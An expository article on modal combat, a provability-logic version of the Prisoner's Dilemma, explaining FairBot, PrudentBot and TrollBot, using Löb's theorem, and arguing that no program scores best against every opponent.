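# TrollBot and the absence of an optimal program in modal combat

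## How do FairBot and PrudentBot play the Prisoner's Dilemma by proof?

Modal combat is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for computer programs. Two programs play once. Each receives the other's source code and then chooses its move based on what a standard system of axioms can prove about the other. Some of these programs cooperate with each other but never with a program that defects against them. TrollBot, which is deliberately perverse, cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. Its inventors used it to illustrate why no program is best against every opponent. TrollBot is easiest to understand after FairBot and PrudentBot.

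The theory came out of a workshop held in April 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Barasz and Christiano set it out in full in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), written with Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky. LaVictoire announced the paper in a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote that the ideas went back to earlier discussions of decision theory on the forum.

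### The game

Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators score 2 each and two defectors score 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator 0. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs and describes defecting as destroying 2 units of the opponent's score to gain 1. A player gains that 1 whatever the opponent does, so in the standard analysis of the ordinary one-shot game, both players defect and score 1 each, even though they would score 2 each if both cooperated.

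When programs can read each other's source code, the opponent's move can depend on which program one submits, so one can no longer treat that move as fixed. The obvious way to use the opponent's code is to run it against one's own program and copy its move, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first simulating the second, and so on.

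CliqueBot avoids the loop by comparing texts. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each came up with it in the 1980s. It is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Two CliqueBots also form a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by submitting different code. But the cooperation is fragile, and Critch points out that adding a single comment to one of two identical copies would make them defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, a shorter version of the 2014 paper, that Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory. The two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other because their code was different.

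### What arithmetic can prove about itself

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. It can do this by using proofs about the opponent's behavior. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard axiom system for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what programs do and what PA itself proves. X(Y) denotes the statement that program X cooperates when it plays program Y, and □φ, read "box φ", denotes the statement that PA proves φ. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) stresses an easily missed distinction between asserting that PA proves φ, which is a claim about PA made from outside it, and □φ, which is a sentence of arithmetic that PA can use within a proof.

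Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, since checking a finite proof is a matter of calculation. The reverse step is the delicate one. It seems harmless to add "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", or □φ → φ. Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits this severely:

*If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.*

So PA can prove the reassuring implication only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Now let φ be a contradiction, written ⊥. The implication □⊥ → ⊥ means that □⊥ is false, or that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1 trivially proves that □⊥ is false, because it is PA with that statement added as an axiom. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

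PA can therefore never prove that a program's search for a PA proof will fail. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and every search would succeed, so a proof that some search fails would also prove that PA is consistent. For example, PA easily proves that DefectBot (DB), which always defects, defects against any X, but it cannot prove that there is no PA proof of DB cooperating. PA+1 can, because a PA proof that DB cooperates would contradict the proof that it defects, and the extra axiom rules out such a contradiction in PA.

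### FairBot

FairBot (FB) cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:

FB(X) = □X(FB)

Here, "=" between two statements means that PA proves them equivalent. Vladimir Slepnev described FairBot on LessWrong in 2010. Its definition mentions FairBot itself, but standard techniques let a program refer to its own code. FairBot's search through proofs has no upper limit, so LaVictoire and colleagues imagine that such a program can consult an oracle that reports whether a proof exists. FairBot is unexploitable so long as PA proves only true statements, because a proof that the opponent cooperates then guarantees that the opponent does cooperate.

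Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this game, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. The clearest version of the proof uses two separately written FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the statement that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and B the statement that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁.

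1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. This is just what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. PA proves (□A and □B) → (A and B). This joins the two halves of line 1.
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of a joint statement yields a proof of each part.
4. PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). Line 3 leads into line 2.
5. PA proves A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

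Up to line 4, the argument establishes only that cooperation would follow from a proof of it. Löb's theorem then implies that A and B are provable, so both searches succeed. The argument doesn't depend on how either program is written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues note that they don't even need to search in the same formal system.

Swapping cooperation and defection in the argument for mutual cooperation does not give a proof of mutual defection. FB₁ defects when there is *no* proof of B, the statement that FB₂ cooperates. To get from "PA proves that FB₂ defects" to "FB₁ defects", PA would have to show that there is no proof of B as well. This would require PA to assume its own consistency, which it cannot prove. LaVictoire attributes the asymmetry between the two outcomes to this limitation.

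Against DefectBot, FairBot defects. DB(FB) is false, so FB(DB) = □⊥, which is also false. Against CooperateBot (CB), the program that always cooperates, FairBot needs only a very short proof, so it cooperates and scores 2, although it could have scored 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues count cooperating with CooperateBot as a fault, though they acknowledge the opposite view, that offering cooperation to those who trust blindly is "a feature, not a bug". They suspect that this view comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person, and they answer it with the example of a cold virus. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, and would rather stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do that, whatever their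 host decides. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting one's friends because the virus caused only mild symptoms. LaVictoire gives a shorter example, that you shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on you.

I find the reply convincing within the game as defined, but it leans on the payoffs.

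If a player cares about what happens to CooperateBot, then 3 and 2 are the wrong payoffs and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire makes this caveat too. A virus that could predict its host and mutate accordingly would not be a CooperateBot, and Barasz and colleagues say one might well negotiate with it.

### PrudentBot

The authors therefore wanted an unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. It was not obvious that one existed. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, failed to cooperate with FairBot, and the group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff had written software to compute the outcomes of matches. The program they then found, PrudentBot (PB), runs two tests and cooperates only if the opponent passes both:

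PB(X) = □X(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The first test is FairBot's. X passes the second if PA proves that, if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. This is equivalent to PA+1 proving that X defects against DefectBot. An opponent that passes the second test does not cooperate unconditionally.

*DefectBot* fails PrudentBot's first test because PA does not prove that it cooperates, so both programs defect. As with FairBot, PB(DB) = □⊥, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

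CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and scores 3. PB(CB), the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot, reduces to □□⊥, "PA proves that PA is inconsistent". Refuting this statement requires PA+2.

*FairBot* passes the second test because FB(DB) = □⊥, and PA+1 proves that □⊥ is false. PA can verify that FairBot passes, so PrudentBot's rule reduces to PB(FB) = □FB(PB). FairBot's rule gives FB(PB) = □PB(FB). These two equations are the two halves of line 1 in the proof above, so both programs cooperate.

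*PrudentBot* passes its own second test for the same reason, since PB(DB) = □⊥. Its condition for cooperating with itself then reduces to PB(PB) = □PB(PB), and Löb's theorem again implies cooperation.

| Score of | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On these four opponents PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot and once does better.

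The second test needs PA+1 because it looks for a proof that another proof search fails. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot only because they find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. A PrudentBot that ran both tests in PA would therefore fail its own second test and defect against itself. Running the second test in PA+2 or higher is safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. For example, a commenter in the online discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates with X when PA proves that PA proves that X cooperates with it. The program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it because the program's defection against DefectBot depends on the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. A PrudentBot that ran its second test in PA+2 would cooperate with it.

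Real programs cannot search forever, but Critch proved that two FairBots limited to proofs of k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this result by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, though Levine lists finding an explicit value for k as an open problem. When proof length is limited, PrudentBot has no stronger proof system to use, and Duclaux and colleagues show that its cooperation with itself and with FairBot then depends on an unsolved question about the length of consistency proofs.

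### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a wider class. A modal agent is a program whose move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Formally, X is a modal agent if there is a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) = φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the simpler agents and every statement about Z's moves sits inside a box. The rank of an agent keeps track of "simpler". An agent of rank 0 refers to no other agents, and an agent of rank k refers only to agents of rank below k. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot, which refers to DefectBot, has rank 1.

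The boxes are what give every match a single definite outcome. Without them, two programs that each copy the other's move could consistently both cooperate or both defect, and a copier facing a program that does the opposite of its opponent would have no consistent outcome at all. With them, one can work out a match level by level, using a method that logicians call Kripke semantics. At level 0, every boxed statement counts as true, as it would if PA were inconsistent. At each later level, a boxed statement counts as true if its contents were true at all earlier levels. Moves at one level thus depend only on the levels before it, and there is just one way to fill them in. After finitely many levels the moves stop changing, and those final moves are the real outcome. Here are the moves of the first-named program in three matches:

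| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

The general theorem behind this is that such systems of boxed equations always have a solution, that any two solutions are provably equivalent, and that a computer can construct one. *A primer on provability logic*, a post for readers of MIRI's work, notes that the logic is hard to decide in the worst case (the problem is PSPACE-complete). Barasz and Herreshoff's software was still fast enough to verify the examples in the 2014 paper.

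Modal agents also respond only to an opponent's behavior. If PA proves that two programs make the same move against every opponent, then every modal agent treats them alike, even if their comments, variable names or programming languages differ. This is because the inputs to a modal agent's formula are the opponent's moves, and provably equivalent inputs give provably equivalent results. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a reworded one.

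PrudentBot needs a third program, or something like it. Barasz and colleagues proved that any modal agent of rank 0 that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent X has only one input, the opponent's move against X. CooperateBot always cooperates. FairBot's move is □X(FB), and if PA proves X(FB), then PA also proves □X(FB), so FairBot's cooperation is just as provable as CooperateBot's. X therefore receives equivalent inputs in the two matches and has to make the same move in both. To cooperate with FairBot and still take the 3 points from CooperateBot, an agent needs to look at how those two play against a program they treat differently, such as DefectBot.

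## What does TrollBot do, and why does it rule out an optimal program?

PrudentBot did at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents tried so far. It is natural to ask whether PrudentBot, or some improvement on it, gets the best available score against every opponent. TrollBot (TB) is a short illustration of why no program can. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

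TB(X) = □X(DB)

The formula refers to DefectBot, which has rank 0, so TrollBot is a modal agent of rank 1, like PrudentBot. Its test is nearly the reverse of PrudentBot's second test, which requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The formula does not depend on how the opponent plays against TrollBot.

Barasz and colleagues mention TrollBot parenthetically in their section on obstacles to optimality, as an example of a more general claim. In his 2013 post, LaVictoire wrote that the group had "taken to jokingly calling that agent TrollBot". He used it as an example of an opponent that treats CooperateBot better than it treats PrudentBot, and added that nobody would write such a program in order to win.

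### TrollBot's matches

One finds TrollBot's move against X by working out X(DB) and putting a box in front of the result. *A primer on provability logic* notes why this works: provably equivalent formulas are interchangeable even inside a box.

CooperateBot provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and both score 2. DefectBot provably defects against a copy of itself, so TB(DB) = □⊥. This is false, so TrollBot and DefectBot both defect.

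FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, so TB(FB) = □□⊥. PA proves only true statements, so □□⊥ is false, and so is any longer string of boxes in front of ⊥. TrollBot therefore defects. FairBot finds no proof that TrollBot cooperates, so it defects too.

PrudentBot's move against DefectBot is also □⊥, so TrollBot makes the same move against PrudentBot as against FairBot. TrollBot passes PrudentBot's second test, because PA+1 proves that TrollBot defects against DefectBot, but fails the first, because PA does not prove that TrollBot cooperates with PrudentBot.

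The article *Modal combat* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, leaves TrollBot's match against itself as an exercise. Both copies defect, because TrollBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, which makes its move against itself □□⊥.

| Opponent X | X(DB) | TB(X) | X(TB) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | true | true | true | both cooperate, 2 each |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | □⊥ | ⊥ | both defect, 1 each |
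| FairBot | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | both defect, 1 each |
| PrudentBot | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | both defect, 1 each |
| TrollBot | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□⊥ | both defect, 1 each |

### Cooperation that PA cannot prove

Arbital also describes TrollBot more briefly as cooperating with you if and only if you cooperate with DefectBot. This is correct for all five opponents in the table, but it leaves out the word "provably", which matters for some other opponents.

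The agent X(Z) = ¬□Z(X) cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Against DefectBot, its move is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. This is true, so X cooperates with DefectBot. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that X cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot defects against X. Since TrollBot defects, PA does not prove that it cooperates, so X cooperates with TrollBot as well. X scores 0 against both opponents because it cooperates and they defect.

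The shorthand holds in one direction. If TrollBot cooperates with X, then PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so X does cooperate with DefectBot. This direction is enough for the argument against an optimal program.

### Why no program does best against both DefectBot and TrollBot

Against DefectBot, a program scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the best reply is to defect. But a program that defects against DefectBot cannot get TrollBot to cooperate, so it scores at most 1 against TrollBot.

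Other programs score much more than 1. One of them is UnfairBot, which a commenter defined under LaVictoire's post. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it:

UB(Z) = □¬Z(UB)

DefectBot provably defects, so UnfairBot provably cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot therefore cooperates with UnfairBot. PA can prove that TrollBot cooperates, and would be inconsistent if it also proved that TrollBot defects. UnfairBot therefore finds no proof that TrollBot defects, so it defects and scores 3, the highest score in the game.

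| Program | Score against DefectBot | Score against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot, FairBot or PrudentBot | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 |
| UnfairBot | 0 | 3 |
| X(Z) = ¬□Z(X) | 0 | 0 |

The best available scores are thus 1 against DefectBot and 3 against TrollBot, and no program gets both. Scoring 1 against DefectBot requires defecting against it, while scoring 3 against TrollBot requires provably cooperating with DefectBot. This applies to every program, modal or not, because a program makes only one move against DefectBot. Giving up the point against DefectBot can also raise a player's total. A player who faced each opponent once would score 3 with UnfairBot and only 2 with PrudentBot.

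Arbital uses TrollBot to show a slightly different result, that no unexploitable modal agent can get cooperation from every opponent that cooperates with at least one program. TrollBot is such an opponent because it cooperates with CooperateBot. But any program that gets TrollBot's cooperation has to cooperate with DefectBot, which defects in return, so that program is exploitable.

### Any difference in behavior can be punished

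Excluding TrollBot by hand would still leave other opponents like it. Barasz and colleagues claim that for any two modal agents X and Y, either X and Y make the same move against every modal agent, or some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.

The paper states this without proof, but a short proof constructs the required agent, Z, from an opponent that X and Y treat differently.

1. Suppose that X and Y do not always make the same move. Then there is a modal agent W such that one of them cooperates with W and the other defects.
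2. X(W) and Y(W) each reduce to a sentence that contains nothing but ⊥, boxes and logical connectives. As Boolos (2010) shows in *On GL*, a chapter on the logic of provability, every such sentence is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not".
3. All of these strings are false, and PA+n proves the falsity of every string with up to n boxes. For a large enough n, PA+n therefore proves what X does against W and what Y does against W.
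4. If X cooperates with W, let Z cooperate with an opponent V exactly when PA+n proves that V cooperates with W. If X defects against W, let Z cooperate exactly when PA+n proves that V defects against W.
5. PA+n proves that X makes the required move, so Z cooperates with X. Y makes the opposite move, and PA+n proves only true statements, so Z finds no proof and defects against Y.

Written out for the case in which X cooperates with W, the new agent is

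Z(V) = □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → V(W))

where □ⁿ⊥ stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front. This is a modal agent, with a rank one higher than W's. TrollBot is what one gets when W is DefectBot, n is 0 and cooperation is the required move.

The third step generalizes a footnote in which LaVictoire and colleagues remark that, for any two agents in their paper, some PA+n settles the match between them. PA alone would not be enough for the proof. If PA were inconsistent, every boxed statement would be true, and a modal agent would make the same move against all opponents. PA cannot rule this case out, so it can never prove that the agent makes any other move. For PrudentBot that one move is cooperation, so an agent meant to favor PrudentBot for defecting against CooperateBot has to look for a proof of the defection in PA+2.

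The commenter who defined UnfairBot used the same fact to find another pair of opponents that no modal agent can get to cooperate. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and UnfairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X defects against it. PA can prove only cooperation or only defection about a given modal agent, so no modal agent gets cooperation from both. Reading the opponent's source code doesn't help against DefectBot and TrollBot, but it does help against this pair. A program that isn't a modal agent can cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to FairBot's and defect otherwise. PA proves both moves, so both opponents cooperate, and the program gets 2 against FairBot and 3 against UnfairBot, the best available scores.

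An agent scores 3 or 2 against a cooperator and 1 or 0 against a defector. Since Z cooperates with X and defects against Y, X outscores Y against Z whatever moves X and Y make. Exchanging X and Y in the construction gives another opponent, against which Y outscores X. So if two modal agents ever make different moves against a modal agent, each outscores the other against some opponent, and neither dominates.

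Even two agents that always make the same moves can score differently against the same opponent. DefectBot always defects. The agent N(Z) = □⊥ also always defects, since it would cooperate only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot prove that N defects. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other player defects against CooperateBot will cooperate with DefectBot and defect against N, so DefectBot scores 3 and N scores 1. An opponent that cooperates exactly when there is no such proof will do the reverse, which swaps the scores.

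### Does PrudentBot dominate FairBot?

Arbital states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. On the four opponents in the earlier table this is true, but by the general result it cannot be true of all modal agents. TrollBot is not the counterexample, since FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot and both score 1 against TrollBot. They part ways over CooperateBot, with which FairBot cooperates and PrudentBot does not. So the opponent to try is TrollBot's formula with CooperateBot in DefectBot's place:

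Z(X) = □X(CB)

FairBot provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so Z cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates with Z and scores 2. PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot is □□⊥, so Z's move against PrudentBot is □□□⊥. This formula is false, so Z defects. PrudentBot finds no proof that Z cooperates, so it also defects and scores 1.

FairBot does not dominate PrudentBot either, because PrudentBot scores higher against CooperateBot. PrudentBot also scores higher against the agent that cooperates exactly when PA+2 proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. That agent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against FairBot. It also cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot therefore scores 3 against this agent, and FairBot scores 1.

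| Opponent cooperates exactly when... | FairBot's score | PrudentBot's score |
|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the other player cooperates with DefectBot (TrollBot) | 1 | 1 |
| PA proves that the other player cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 1 |
| PA+2 proves that the other player defects against CooperateBot | 1 | 3 |

A commenter under LaVictoire's post arrived at much the same counterexample by adapting tit-for-tat to a game with only one round. Tit-for-tat normally copies the opponent's previous move, but a one-round game has no previous move. The commenter's level-1 program instead simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. The level-2 program simulates the opponent against the level-1 program, and so on. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the level-1 program defects against PrudentBot, and mutual defection continues at every higher level. Someone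 replied, agreeing that this was a good example of an opponent that punishes a player for playing correctly against another program. It is also less perverse than TrollBot, because the level-1 program checks whether a player cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which some people would consider a reasonable test.

### Programs that respond to source code

It is much easier to show that no program is optimal if opponents may respond to anything in a program's code. Barasz and colleagues do this in two sentences by considering, for any program X, an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X scores at most 1 against this opponent, while DefectBot scores 3. If X is DefectBot, a copy of it with an extra comment scores 3. Commenters on LaVictoire's post described the opposite, "ServantOfX" programs, which cooperate with the exact source code of X and defect against all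 other programs. X does better than any rival in a population of these.

Well before this, economists including Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) had studied limits on rational play between computing machines.

This easier result relies on an opponent that singles out one exact text, regardless of how the program plays. One could still ask for a program that is optimal against opponents that don't do this. Modal agents are a natural class to consider because they ignore wording, so none of them can be a ServantOfX.

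TrollBot defeats that hope, because it responds only to what PA can prove about its opponent's behavior. The conflict is also harder to avoid than the one over source code, where each program X needs an opponent built specifically for it, and a different program could do perfectly well against that opponent. Here, DefectBot and TrollBot can be chosen before seeing any of the candidates, and every program falls short of the best available score against at least one of them.

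## Does any weaker standard of optimality survive?

One objection is that nobody would enter TrollBot in a real contest. It defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which would both cooperate with a better-designed program, and it gains nothing by doing so.

Barasz and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In practice, they expect opponents like CooperateBot and DefectBot, which predict nothing, and opponents like FairBot and PrudentBot, which respond sensibly to predictions. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" against these and don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They leave open whether this reasoning can be made formal. A commenter on LaVictoire's post asked how one might justify ignoring such opponents. Someone who was evidently a co-author replied that the group had worked on this for a while and found nothing satisfactory.

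Opponents that treat players arbitrarily may be less rare than the objection assumes. Another commenter pointed out that many people consider certain strategies in economic games unfair for basically arbitrary reasons, and that unfamiliar intelligences might do the same. Filan (2026), in *49*, a podcast interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, gives an example from an actual tournament. Entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on which program would win. Filan realized afterwards that an entrant should have written two programs that cooperated with their third and defected against everyone else's, then bet on the third. These would have been ServantOfX programs rather than TrollBots, because they respond to source code, but an entrant would have had an ordinary reason to write them.

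### Survival in a population

In 2013, a commenter proposed a formal test in which programs play each other repeatedly and reproduce according to their scores. TrollBots should dwindle to almost nothing from nearly any diverse starting population, and programs that don't last could be ignored. The commenter was probably Vaniver, whom a later reader credits with a promising way to identify TrollBots.

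In the simplest case, FairBots make up a share x of the population and TrollBots make up the rest. A FairBot scores 2 against other FairBots and 1 against TrollBots, so it averages 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x. TrollBots average only 1, so their share declines, as intended.

However, the result depends on having FairBots in the population. The later reader suggested calling a program a troll if it can't survive on its own or in a population with only CooperateBots and DefectBots. TrollBot survives in both cases, so it isn't a troll by this definition. If the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots and TrollBots are c, d and t, their average scores are 2(c + t), 1 + 2c and 1 + c. DefectBots outscore TrollBots by c, so TrollBots decline relative to DefectBots only while there are CooperateBots. Once TrollBots make up less than half of the population, DefectBots also outscore CooperateBots and drive them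 out. Everyone left then scores 1, and the remaining TrollBots stay. Adding FairBots changes this, because a FairBot outscores a TrollBot by the FairBots' share of the population.

In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot scores 2, just as a FairBot does, so CooperateBots can multiply by chance. If they come to outnumber the FairBots, DefectBots do better than either. A commenter concluded that a population of FairBots is liable to end up as DefectBots, and that starting with PrudentBots wouldn't help, since FairBots can spread among them unpunished. A population of identical CliqueBots punishes every deviation. The collapse into DefectBots takes some bad luck, because any FairBots that survive until the DefectBots have eliminated the CooperateBots average 1 + x again and spread. Still, a standard based on stability favors CliqueBot, even though its fragile cooperation was the reason for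 looking for something better.

### The best program depends on the field

Programs can also do well against opponents that wouldn't last. In a fixed field of DefectBots and TrollBots, where TrollBots make up a share t, PrudentBot scores 1 against both. UnfairBot, which cooperates when it can prove that its opponent defects, scores 0 against DefectBot and 3 against TrollBot. Its average is therefore 3t, which is higher than PrudentBot's when TrollBots make up more than one third of the field.

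A commenter described the general pattern with a pair of programs. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. TrollBot is roughly a MamaBear whose BabyBear is DefectBot. If BabyBear's move doesn't depend on yours, cooperating with it loses 1 point against BabyBear and gains 2 against MamaBear. Cooperating therefore raises your total score when there is more than one MamaBear for every two BabyBears, which is the same threshold of one third. The commenter noted that the actual ratio is an empirical question.

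The one-round version of tit-for-tat, which its inventor called PsTitTatBot[N], for "pseudo tit-for-tat", gives a longer chain of such pairs, with CooperateBot at level 0. Commenters suggested programs that would recognize the family and choose a move according to N. Two of their suggestions appear in the last two rows:

| Score against PsTitTatBot[N] | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
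| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects only at level 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates only at odd levels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

None of the four programs is best at every level. PrudentBot outscores FairBot if CooperateBots are more common than all the higher levels together. One reply in the thread defended PrudentBot by arguing that CooperateBots occur naturally. The program in the third row outscores PrudentBot if levels 2 and above are together more common than level 1.

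One could fix the mix of opponents in advance. Another commenter suggested an "average" environment in which programs with simpler code are more common. This would give a definite answer, but the environment would still include TrollBot, whose formula is shorter than PrudentBot's.

### Two obstacles without punishment

Barasz and colleagues describe two further obstacles that would remain even if we excluded opponents that punish a player for playing well against someone else.

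JustBot (JB) cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:

JB(X) = □X(FB)

JustBot uses TrollBot's formula with FairBot in place of DefectBot. Cooperating with FairBot is the best reply to FairBot, so JustBot doesn't penalize good play. The best reply to JustBot is to defect, since its move doesn't depend on how its opponent plays against it. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact source code and defects against everything else scores 2 against FairBot and 3 against JustBot.

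No modal agent can do this. JustBot and FairBot use the same formula, so they provably make the same move against every opponent, and a modal agent must make the same move against both. If it defects against JustBot, it also defects against FairBot. JustBot then finds no proof that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so it defects. A modal agent therefore scores at most 2 against JustBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both score 2, so JustBot is an obstacle only if one compares modal agents with programs outside their class.

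WaitFairBot is a problem even within the class. It is a family of modal agents, one for each whole number K:

WFB_K(X) = ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ and □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB_K))

The second half is FairBot's test, carried out in PA+K. The first half is true, but PA+K cannot prove it. In the level-by-level method for working out matches, the first half is false at every level up to K, so WaitFairBot is indistinguishable from DefectBot through level K. From level K + 1 on, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated with it at every earlier level from K onward.

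Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails this test when K is large enough. The proof idea is as follows.

1. A modal agent's moves against DefectBot stop changing after finitely many levels. If the agent defects against DefectBot, there is some level n from which it always defects.
2. Choose K to be at least n. A modal agent's move at level K depends only on earlier levels, where WaitFairBot and DefectBot behave identically, so at level K the agent defects against WaitFairBot.
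3. From level K + 1 on, WaitFairBot's test takes this defection into account. The test fails at all of these levels, and WaitFairBot defects for good.

For any particular K there is a good reply, which is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1). Here are the moves when K is 1, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
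| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot₁ against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot using PA+2 | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot₁ against FairBot using PA+2 | D | D | C | C |

The stronger FairBot cooperates long enough for WaitFairBot to start cooperating, but it too stops too soon against some WaitFairBot with a larger K. CooperateBot gets cooperation from the whole family but loses to DefectBot. So any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBot, although another modal agent that also defects against DefectBot would have achieved it.

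Barasz and colleagues suggest that a modest extension of the framework might remove some of the obstacles, for example by letting agents reason about all programs of a certain kind at once.

### Equilibrium

Game theorists usually don't require a program to be best against every opponent. In a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium between programs, each program only has to be a best reply to the other. FairBot and PrudentBot form such an equilibrium. Both score 2 when they play each other, and a player who switched programs would gain only by scoring 3, which requires defecting while the opponent cooperates. This can't happen because FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. The same argument works for any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other.

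TrollBot fails the test because no equilibrium in which each player picks a single program can include it. The best reply to TrollBot scores 3 and leaves it with 0, but its owner could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot instead. This is a better formal reason for setting TrollBot aside than the population argument, since it doesn't depend on which other programs are competing.

Too many other programs also meet this standard. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, and so are two DefectBots. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other submits FairBot, the programs defect against each other, even though each cooperates in equilibrium with its own copy.

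Mennen (2017), in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, asked how well equilibrium works as a standard in general. FairBot against PrudentBot is even a strong equilibrium, meaning that the two players couldn't both gain by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

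The result is worse for matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Mennen proved that the modal version has no equilibrium, even if players choose their agents at random. The proof uses PerseveranceBot, which at each level makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the level before. A modal agent's moves eventually settle, so for any finite set of modal agents, a PerseveranceBot that stops adjusting late enough beats them all. Modal agents can be listed one by one, so any random strategy puts nearly all its probability on some finite set of them. Either player can therefore win with a probability as close to 1 as desired against any fixed strategy of the other, which rules out an equilibrium. As with WaitFairBot, the weakness is that a modal agent looks only finitely many levels ahead.

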